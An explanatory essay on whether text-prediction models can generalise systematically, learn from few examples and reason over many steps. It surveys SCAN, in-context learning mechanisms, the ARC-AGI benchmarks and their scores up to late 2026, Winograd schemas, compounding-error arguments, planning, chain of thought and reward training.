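The bad news came from an experiment that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018 as *Generalization without Systematicity*. They invented a small command language called SCAN, with 20,910 possible commands, and trained recurrent networks to translate commands into sequences of actions. One command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the walking comes first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over, and "jump opposite left" means turning left twice and jumping. The correct answer has eleven actions:

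LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

The networks did almost perfectly or very badly, depending on how Lake and Baroni chose the commands to leave out of training. These are the scores of the best network on each test:

| Commands in the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training included only on its own | 90% |
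| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 21% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training included only on its own | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network had learned that "jump" means JUMP and had seen thousands of commands such as "walk twice" and "run around left", but it still couldn't carry out "jump twice". A person who learns a new verb, such as "to dax", understands "dax twice" at once. "Turn left" was easier because the network had also seen its action, LTURN, in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left".

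This was strong evidence that a network can score almost perfectly on held-out text without having learned a rule, since the random test and the "jump" test used the same networks and the same language. It was weaker evidence about networks in general, because SCAN has only four verbs like "jump". When one of them appears in training only as a command by itself, the data give some support for treating it as a special case. In 2022 Arkil Patel and colleagues showed that ordinary networks, including transformers, could combine the new verb with other words almost perfectly after simple changes to the training data, such as adding more verbs.

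A large pretrained model could do SCAN in another way. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Denny Zhou, Nathanael Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used the test with longer action sequences on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. With a few solved commands in its input, the model got 16.7% right. Zhou and colleagues then split the work into two stages. One set of examples showed the model how to break a long command into shorter ones, and a second showed it how to translate the short commands in order, with each answer kept in the input for the next. Accuracy rose to 99.7% with 8 examples for the first stage and 14 for the second, whereas the 2018 networks had trained on more than 16,000. The model followed the pattern in the examples, but people had worked out how to break up the commands.

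Lake and Baroni published their own answer in *Nature* in 2023, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a small standard transformer on about 100,000 made-up languages in turn, each with a few solved examples and some new commands. In one, "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" "three times", so the correct response to "dax fep" was three red circles. In the next language the same words meant something else. Memorising what "dax" meant therefore didn't help, and the network could lower its loss only by working out the meanings from the examples and combining them. On a new language, people and the network both gave the answer the rules called for about four times in five, and they made similar mistakes. A version trained on SCAN with the verbs' meanings shuffled got almost everything in the "jump" test right, but it still failed completely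 on longer action sequences.

The systematicity Fodor and Pylyshyn described can come from training, without symbols being built into the model, if the data keep changing what the words refer to. Lake and Baroni had to design their training data to do this, but ordinary text does it to some extent, since novels introduce new names and contracts define their own terms. The SCAN benchmark is now too easy for leading models, which can write a short program to interpret its commands.

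### Learning from a few examples

Lake had also raised a broader objection with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). People can learn a new concept from one or a few examples and then use it in many ways. Someone who sees one unfamiliar letter can recognise it in other handwriting, copy it and invent another that looks as if it belongs to the same alphabet. The networks of the time needed far more examples. In the Atari game Frostbite, DeepMind's network practised for 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a person scored after two hours. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible, but the network would have to train again. The paper argued that machines would need ready-made assumptions about objects, causes and other minds.

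The gap in Atari games narrowed quickly. In 2021 EfficientZero, a system trained by reward, reached a median score slightly above people's across 26 of the games after two hours of play on each. But it had to learn each game separately.

GPT-3 met the demand through in-context learning, which hardly anyone had planned for. It did a task by continuing a text that began with examples of it. Brown and colleagues tested this on puzzles that were unlikely to occur in ordinary writing, such as removing stray punctuation from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" to get "succession". GPT-3 solved 8% of these with only an instruction and 67% with up to 100 solved examples in its input. It could also use an invented word sensibly after reading a definition, which is close to understanding "dax twice" after learning the verb "dax". Told that to do a "farduddle" is to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sentence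 about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag and started doing "these crazy farduddles".

Lake and colleagues could object that GPT-3 had first been trained on 300 billion tokens, so it was not learning from few examples as a child does. Brown and colleagues couldn't tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples or only recognised tasks from its training.

A later test makes recognition less plausible. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and barely appears on the web. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book of about 500 pages, a word list and some 400 translated sentences as input. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. But Seth Aycock and colleagues found in the same year that nearly all of the book's benefit came from its translated example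 sentences rather than its explanations of the grammar. At that point, models could learn a language from their input, but they relied more on examples than on stated rules.

### How in-context learning works

One explanation is that the model uses the examples to narrow down which kind of text it is reading. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) described this as Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence:

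P(answer | examples, question) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | examples, question)

The sum runs over all the tasks the model learned in pretraining. If each example is four times as probable under task A as under task B, three examples shift the odds in favour of A by a factor of 64. This requires no special mechanism, because a good predictor has to make the same inference to tell whether a page is a recipe or a court judgment.

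Sewon Min and colleagues found support for this view in 2022. They replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, so that a negative film review might be labelled "positive", and accuracy barely fell in most of the models they tested, including GPT-3. The models apparently used the examples to recognise the task and the form of the answer, and relied on their earlier training for the rest. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed all the labels in the examples. Small models did not follow the reversal, but the largest did and labelled good reviews negative. Larger models therefore do learn a relation from the examples, even one that contradicts what they learned in training.

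*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a circuit made of two attention heads, the units that carry out the lookup in a transformer. Suppose a story mentions Janelle Okafor and later continues with "Janelle". A head in an early layer has marked each position with the token before it, so the position of "Okafor" is marked with "Janelle". At the second "Janelle", a head in a later layer finds that position and raises the probability of "Okafor". The circuit works for almost any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. It amounts to the rule "what followed X before will follow X again", where X can be anything, and it emerged from prediction training without anyone building variables into the network. This is the best direct answer to Marcus, though it is one very simple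 rule.

There is good evidence that these circuits drive in-context learning in small models. The circuits form during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly become better at predicting late tokens in a passage than early ones. One-layer transformers can't form the circuits and don't show this sudden improvement. Removing the circuits' attention heads from small models takes away most of their in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied mainly on evidence that the two changes happen at the same time. Also, being better at predicting late tokens isn't the same as learning a task from examples.

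Another group of studies suggests that a transformer can run a learning procedure while it reads. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on sequences of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, where each sequence had its own randomly chosen linear rule linking the y's to the x's. Given a new rule, the transformers predicted the next y about as well as the best standard method of fitting a line. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in the same year how attention could do this. Start from a rule with all its weights at zero and make one correction of the usual kind, with step size η. The weights become w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

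w · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Attention without the softmax computes the same thing. It compares the query x with each key xᵢ and adds up the values yᵢ, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. So reading the examples can have the same effect as a step of training. But the researchers trained these transformers specifically for this task, and it's doubtful that language models do anything this simple when they read film reviews.

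All three explanations can be partly true, because one describes what the model infers, another the circuits that move information around, and the third the procedures those circuits could implement. Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) asked why training produces in-context learning at all. They trained transformers on sequences of labeled handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared when the data shared two features with natural text: many rare items, and items that tended to appear in clusters. When the data had a few common items spread evenly, the networks stored the labels in their weights instead. Lake and Baroni's training on ever-changing languages also fits this pattern.

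### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, thought that people were testing for the wrong thing. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is no sign of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" as much skill as they like with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have used general intelligence to learn it. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is:

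intelligence = average over tasks of [value of the task × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the shortest solution that the training examples don't already supply. If the examples supply the whole solution, the difficulty is zero and solving the task adds nothing to the system's score. All these quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so they, like Solomonoff's weights, can't be computed exactly. Chollet presented this as a useful definition, not the only correct one.

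Chollet proposed a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has an average of about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, and the second contains only the shape that occurs most often. This puzzle requires recognising objects, telling them apart and counting them, but no language or schooling. Chollet restricted the test to such "core knowledge", which psychologists think people have from birth or early childhood, so that neither people nor machines could gain much from knowing more. Every puzzle has a different rule, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles secret.

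Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to tackle the test, and suggested an automated search for short programs that fit the examples. He called his claims for the test highly speculative and warned that it might be solvable through shortcuts that require no intelligence.

### Results on ARC-AGI

For five years, prediction alone made almost no progress on the ARC tests. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o. Two people who tried the secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Programs that simply tried combinations of hand-written operations could reach up to 50%. Even GPT-4.5, which answered without a reasoning stage, scored only about 10%.

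The same models did much better as part of a search. ARC Prize reported that Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle. The search could discard most of the candidates without knowing the answer, because any program that fails on the puzzle's own examples is wrong. The best score in ARC Prize's 2024 competition rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). The leading teams used test-time training, which briefly adjusts a model's weights on the examples of each new puzzle.

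In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reward to reason before answering, scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts at each puzzle it scored 87.5%, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet guessed that o3 searched through possible chains of thought, but OpenAI had not described the method. The o3 released in April 2025 was a different model.

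The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025, with harder puzzles that at least two untrained people had each solved. In Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, the best score in that year's competition is 24%, from a system that combined test-time training with large amounts of synthetic puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% by itself and 54% inside a loop that checked and revised its answers. In later models the ability seems to come with the model:

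| System | What it added to pretraining | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Nothing | 0% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Tuning as an assistant | 5% | – |
| GPT-4o with Greenblatt's search (2024) | 2,048 candidate programs per puzzle | 43% | – |
| o3 preview (2024) | Training by reward, up to 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Training by reward, long reasoning | 98.5% | 89.2% |
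| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Training by reward, long reasoning | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The 2026 figures are from ARC Prize. They outdate a claim in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, which in March 2026 still cited the "persistent difficulty" of ARC puzzles for large networks as support for Fodor and Pylyshyn's side.

Some of the improvement may come from practice. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of plain numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses these colours, though nobody had mentioned ARC or colours in the prompt. The researchers inferred that the training data contained many ARC puzzles, but could not measure how much this helped. The secret puzzles have their own rules, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but it could have learned what sorts of rules the designers like.

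Several very small networks have learned ARC rules without any pretraining on text. CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, has 76,000 weights and starts from random values on every puzzle. It looks for the shortest description of that one puzzle, an approach close to Solomonoff's theory, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, turned the grids into sequences of tokens and trained a small transformer from scratch to predict the next one, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Trained only to model sequences, on about a thousand puzzles instead of the web, it scored 44% on the public puzzles, far above GPT-4o's 5%. GPT-4o's low score therefore doesn't show that predicting tokens can't produce abstract rules. It seems more likely that GPT-4o did badly because pretraining on text gave it too little practice with grids, and because it had to answer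 before it could test a guess.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. The player must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, and it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules in a shorthand it made up as it went.

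The software around the model accounts for part of this rise, an effect that OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described with the earlier GPT-5.6. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, from a "provider adapter", which preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. The standard setup is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since people don't lose their train of thought after every move.

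Whether these models are intelligent by Chollet's definition depends on how one counts experience. Within a game, they now learn with fewer actions than most people. But they have had far more training than any person, and his formula divides by experience. Only experience relevant to the task counts, however, and Chollet designed the tests so that little beyond core knowledge would be relevant. If he succeeded, the trillions of tokens of law and chemistry in their training hardly matter, but if practice on similar games helps a great deal, the models' efficiency comes partly from that practice.

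Cheaper systems followed within months. In the foundation's 2026 competition, entrants had to work offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with a best score of 91.25%, and that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open Chinese language model. For the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, copies of the model write and test programs. For the ARC-AGI-3 games, they try short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed and rejected rules. The model's weights don't change during a game, so anything it learns about the rules comes from reading its own notes. Some of Frieder's best submissions used weights already trained with reinforcement learning, and he credits the result to many such choices together.

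The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Chollet wrote in 2024 that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Ordinary people also find it hard to come up with new ideas, so a low score on the new test would be weaker evidence that models lack general intelligence than their low early scores on the previous tests.

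## Whether a predictor could reason and plan over many steps

Applying one rule is easier than applying two hundred in a row, each to the previous result. Long multiplication, route planning and mathematical proof all require such chains, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

### Running programs and resolving pronouns

In an early test, *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014) trained an LSTM to read short computer programs one character at a time and predict what they would print. One program sets a variable to 8,584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567, so the correct output is 25,011. The network had 2.5 million weights and no built-in information that "+" means addition or that 7 comes after 6. A person would face a similar difficulty if they had to learn the task from programs in which every character had been swapped for another according to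 a secret code.

The order of the training examples mattered a great deal. Starting with easy programs and moving to harder ones sometimes gave worse results than training on hard ones throughout. Mixing programs of every difficulty while gradually raising the level worked better, and the LSTM trained this way added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy.

That figure overstates the network's ability to add, because it counts single characters, and the network received the correct earlier digits before it guessed each new one. A network that gets each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole ten-digit sum right only about 90% of the time. The programs were also simple enough to evaluate in one pass with a fixed amount of memory. Current models write and debug whole applications, and can run a program when they need its output.

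The Winograd Schema Challenge tested everyday reasoning. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011 and described it more fully in 2012 with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They expected a machine would need common sense to pass, since the two sentences differ by only one word.

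A text predictor can take the test without any special training. Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le showed in 2018 that it's enough to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which version the model finds more probable. Most of the scores below are for a standard set of 273 sentences, but the 2016 competition used 60 similar problems, taken mostly from books:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
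| Best of six competition entries (2016) | 58% |
| Trinh and Le's LSTMs, trained only on prediction (2018) | 64% |
| GPT-2, trained only on prediction (2019) | 71% |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on pronoun problems (May 2019) | 72.5% |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on a much larger set (November 2019) | 90.1% |
| GPT-3, trained only on prediction (2020) | 88% |
| People | about 95% |

Brown and colleagues found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training text, though in a different format, and the model's accuracy was slightly lower on the others. Another problem is that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by word association, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan and colleagues, 2022). For example, people often repair roofs and seldom repair trees. Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks and leave the problem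 of understanding untouched. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, accept that he was right.

Training on text prediction got GPT-3 most of the way to human scores on Winograd schemas, without anyone writing down facts about everyday objects such as suitcases. Few people expected that in 2011, when the test was proposed. But each schema needs only one or two inferences, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could manage a long argument. The test has also been too easy for leading models for years.

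### Compounding errors

The best-known argument against long reasoning by prediction is a short calculation. Yann LeCun popularised it in talks, including LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, where a slide calls such language models "doomed". Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

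P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is right 0.004% of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. Lower error rates only delay the collapse:

| Error per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

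LeCun added that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last is the most doubtful. If a model writes that 17 times 24 is 398, checks the product another way, gets 408 and corrects itself, the answer still counts as wrong under the formula. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a similar decline but explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

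Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery at each step. If a system on track goes wrong with probability e and one off track recovers with probability r, then in the long run it is on track for this share of the time:

r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91%, whether the answer has a thousand tokens or a million. Nobody has fitted this to a real system yet, but it shows that a small chance of recovery is enough to stop the exponential decline.

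Errors also matter more at some tokens than at others. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite measurements in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended much on distant context. If only 90 of an answer's 1,000 tokens could ruin it, each with probability 0.01, the answer would be correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token could ruin it. But if the number of critical tokens grows in proportion to length, the chance of a correct answer still falls exponentially. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number grows more slowly.

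There is also evidence that the formula can be too optimistic. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But when the models had to answer directly, even the best of the small open models tested, which had 32 billion weights, got all of the first 15 turns right less than half the time. The error rate per turn rose as the task went on.

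To find out why, the researchers altered the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the more mistakes a model made at turn 100, even though each new step needed only one more addition. This follows directly from training on prediction, since a text full of arithmetic mistakes probably continues with another one. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect. Models trained by reward to reason before answering didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

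Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without error. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. That improvement of less than one percentage point would look like stagnation on a test of single steps, yet it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long. When models had to add up many numbers in one turn, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning failed at even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, built from the same pretrained model, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy. If the error rate were constant, that would require about one error per 10,000 steps.

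All of these models have since been replaced. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model works through MD5, a standard procedure for computing a file's digital fingerprint, in a 196-step transcript. Each step uses the results of earlier ones, and a single wrong bit would normally ruin the final result. To make the arithmetic reliable, the researchers had the model repeat small calculations and compare the answers. This is another way to violate LeCun's third assumption.

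### When training teaches a shortcut

Compounding errors are a problem for a model that predicts each step fairly well. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) also worried that training on next tokens might fail to produce a good predictor in the first place. Checking and correcting wouldn't help then, because the model would have no good plan to recover.

Their test is a map of one-way connections with several separate arms leading out from a starting point. Here is a tiny example with two arms:

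| Part of the problem | Content |
|---|---|
| Connections, in shuffled order | 5→2, 7→3, 3→9, 2→4, 7→5, 9→6 |
| Start and goal | 7 and 6 |
| Correct answer | 7, 3, 9, 6 |

The only choice is at the first step, from 7 to either 3 or 5. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, since 6 comes from 9, 9 from 3, and 3 from 7.

During training, however, the network's input includes the correct numbers before the one it has to predict. To predict the 9, it gets "7, 3" and only has to find the connection that starts with 3. It soon learns this lookup, which works for every number after the first step and requires no planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language.

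After that, the network can learn only from the first step, which gives very little guidance. To choose correctly, it must combine several backward lookups. A method with one faulty lookup does no better than guessing, so gradual training has no partial success to build on. With C possible operations at each of l stages, there are Cˡ combinations to search, or 100,000 for ten operations and five stages.

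Transformers and the recurrent design Mamba both failed as predicted. They learned 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new maps of the same shape they found the right path only as often as if they had picked an arm at random. A pretrained GPT-2 did no better. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end. The same networks could learn the task when the answers were written backwards, because every step was then a simple lookup. Training them to predict the whole path without seeing its earlier steps also worked, but only on some of the easier maps.

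Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same thing could happen with stories. A writer may have to choose the ending before the beginning, but a model can learn to continue any beginning plausibly without learning how writers choose the beginning. They had no experiment on stories to support this.

The failure depended on details of the training and the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary next-token training to solve small maps by randomly hiding or replacing some of the earlier numbers during training, so that the network couldn't rely on the simple lookup. The network learned to combine two or three lookups, and from there it could learn the longer search. Success became rarer as the maps grew. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) used branching maps on which the cheat doesn't work.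 Next-token training began to produce planning on these maps, though training to predict several tokens ahead worked better. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) solved nearly every case of the original task by also training the network to predict its own next internal state.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) gave a more surprising reply in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*. They trained networks on the connections of one very large map until the networks had memorized it, and showed them the full paths to only some of its endpoints. The networks then found paths to the other endpoints too. They had arranged the points internally so that points few steps apart on the map were also close together, which turned a long search into something like walking towards a landmark. A predictor may therefore plan much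 better with knowledge stored in its weights than with facts it has just read.

Large language models do some planning ahead. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which simple probes could read two or three upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found stronger evidence in 2025. Before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a couplet, its internal activity already represented a rhyming word, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line leading to a different rhyme. So next-token training can teach planning ahead, at least over a line of verse. Bachmann and Nagarajan identified a real way for this training to fail and argued that the failure would affect tasks that require looking ahead in general. But their main evidence came from one artificial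 task, which networks can learn after small changes, at least on small maps.

### Chain of thought

A model that can write notes can solve the maps more easily by writing the path backwards from the goal, then copying it out in the right order. This is a chain of thought, and it uses only prediction. The model predicts a first step, reads it as part of its input, and predicts the next step from the longer text. Each prediction then only has to cover a small gap, as in the example of the five cups.

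In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues returned to the problem of executing programs. They trained transformers to write the value of each variable after each line, which improved the models' predictions of the final output. A year later, Jason Wei and colleagues got a similar effect without changing any weights, by putting eight worked examples into the input of Google's PaLM. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. Small models gained nothing, because the steps they wrote were fluent but illogical. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" alone could raise a GPT-3 model's score on simpler arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

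Xuezhi Wang and colleagues then had PaLM write many solutions to each problem and choose the most common answer, which raised its score from 57% to 74%. Like Mahoney's rule of always giving the most likely answer, this works when the mistakes differ from one solution to the next, but it doesn't help when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

These results showed that a model can score poorly on reasoning problems even when it is able to solve many of them. PaLM scored 18% and 57% with the same weights, so it had already learned from its training text how to reason through many of the problems it got wrong at 18%. It got them wrong because questions in that text are usually followed by answers, so it predicted an answer straight away.

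Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved how far written steps can go in principle. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which even a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. A linear predictor only adds up weighted inputs and picks the token with the highest total. By itself it can't even compute "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1". But suppose it first writes a token z, which is 1 if both are 1:

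z = 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5

answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2z > 0.5

Both lines are weighted sums with a cut-off, so a linear predictor can learn each of them. Any computation consists of simple steps like these. If the training text shows every step, the predictor only has to learn the individual steps, however complex the whole function is.

The proof also addresses compounding errors. The total error over T steps stays below ε if the error at each step stays below ε/T. Longer chains need more training examples, but the number doesn't grow exponentially with length. In one test, a simple network without attention learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked solutions, and did about as well as a transformer nine times its size.

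The theorem requires the steps to be in the training data. Malach calls the number of steps a problem needs its "length complexity" and notes that supplying them can be impractical. This fits the path-finding failure, where the answers omit the backward path that the network needs before its first step. Nobody can write out the steps of a proof that hasn't been found. A predictor can learn a method of reasoning from people who wrote it down, but Malach's theorem doesn't cover how to find a new one.

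### What reinforcement learning added

Training a model by reward lets it produce the missing steps itself. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, was the first leading reasoning model whose developer explained the method in detail. OpenAI had shown similar gains with o1 four months earlier but kept its method secret.

DeepSeek began with its pretrained model V3 and a large set of problems whose answers a program could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of solutions. Each solution i got a reward rᵢ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and DeepSeek compared it with the rest of the group:

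Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training then made every token of a solution more probable if A was positive and less probable if A was negative. If 2 solutions out of 16 are right, each right one has A = 2.65 and each wrong one has A = −0.38. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

An experimental version, R1-Zero, had no worked examples to imitate at this stage. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6% to 71% with a single attempt per problem. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked and revised its steps. Ordinary text contains few examples of recovering from a mistake, because people usually delete their false starts before they publish, but training with reward led the model to do this often.

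Did this create new abilities, or draw out ones that the pretrained model already had? Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in April 2025 by allowing more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues compared reward-trained models with the pretrained models they came from. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the pretrained models caught up and then solved slightly more problems. Repeated attempts can reveal solutions that a model rarely produces. A model that succeeds only 1% of the time, for example, has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training mostly made models more reliable at choosing good solutions they could already produce.

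Stranger evidence for this view comes from Rulin Shao and colleagues, who raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points by training it with random rewards, compared with 29 points with correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out behaviors that the model already had, such as working through problems in the style of computer code. Training with random rewards failed on models from other families.

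In reply, other researchers questioned both the measure and the amount of training. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer by luck or faulty reasoning. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues also required the reasoning to be correct, the reward-trained models stayed ahead at any number of attempts. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems, and it learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the original could not solve in any number of attempts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model some invented operations on strings of letters, then rewarded it for combining two of them correctly. It then solved many problems that combined three or more, while a model that only imitated correct solutions did not.

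The distinction matters less in practice than the dispute makes it seem. A pretrained model gives almost any text some probability, so whether it can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. Suppose a model gets each step of a 100-step proof right 90% of the time. It will get the whole proof right about once in 38,000 attempts. If training with reward raises the rate to 99.9% per step, it will succeed about nine times in ten. The model could already do each step, but completing the proof is, for practical purposes, a new ability. Yue and colleagues are right that the component skills came from pretraining, at least in the fairly short training runs they studied.

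Evidence from 2026 shows more clearly where reward helps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, included some tasks that call for judgement in its November evaluation. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. A good choice of research topic is much harder to reward, since nobody may know for years whether it was good.

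### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks that text prediction leaves out most of what intelligence is for. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. An animal has goals and can observe whether its actions achieved them. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in this sense, because the prediction doesn't change the world, and the training text doesn't include what would have followed if the model had done something else.

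Sutton hasn't changed his mind since. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls having a goal a central part of intelligence and estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. They argue that no fixed body of training can prepare an agent for everything, because the world is so much more complex than the agent.

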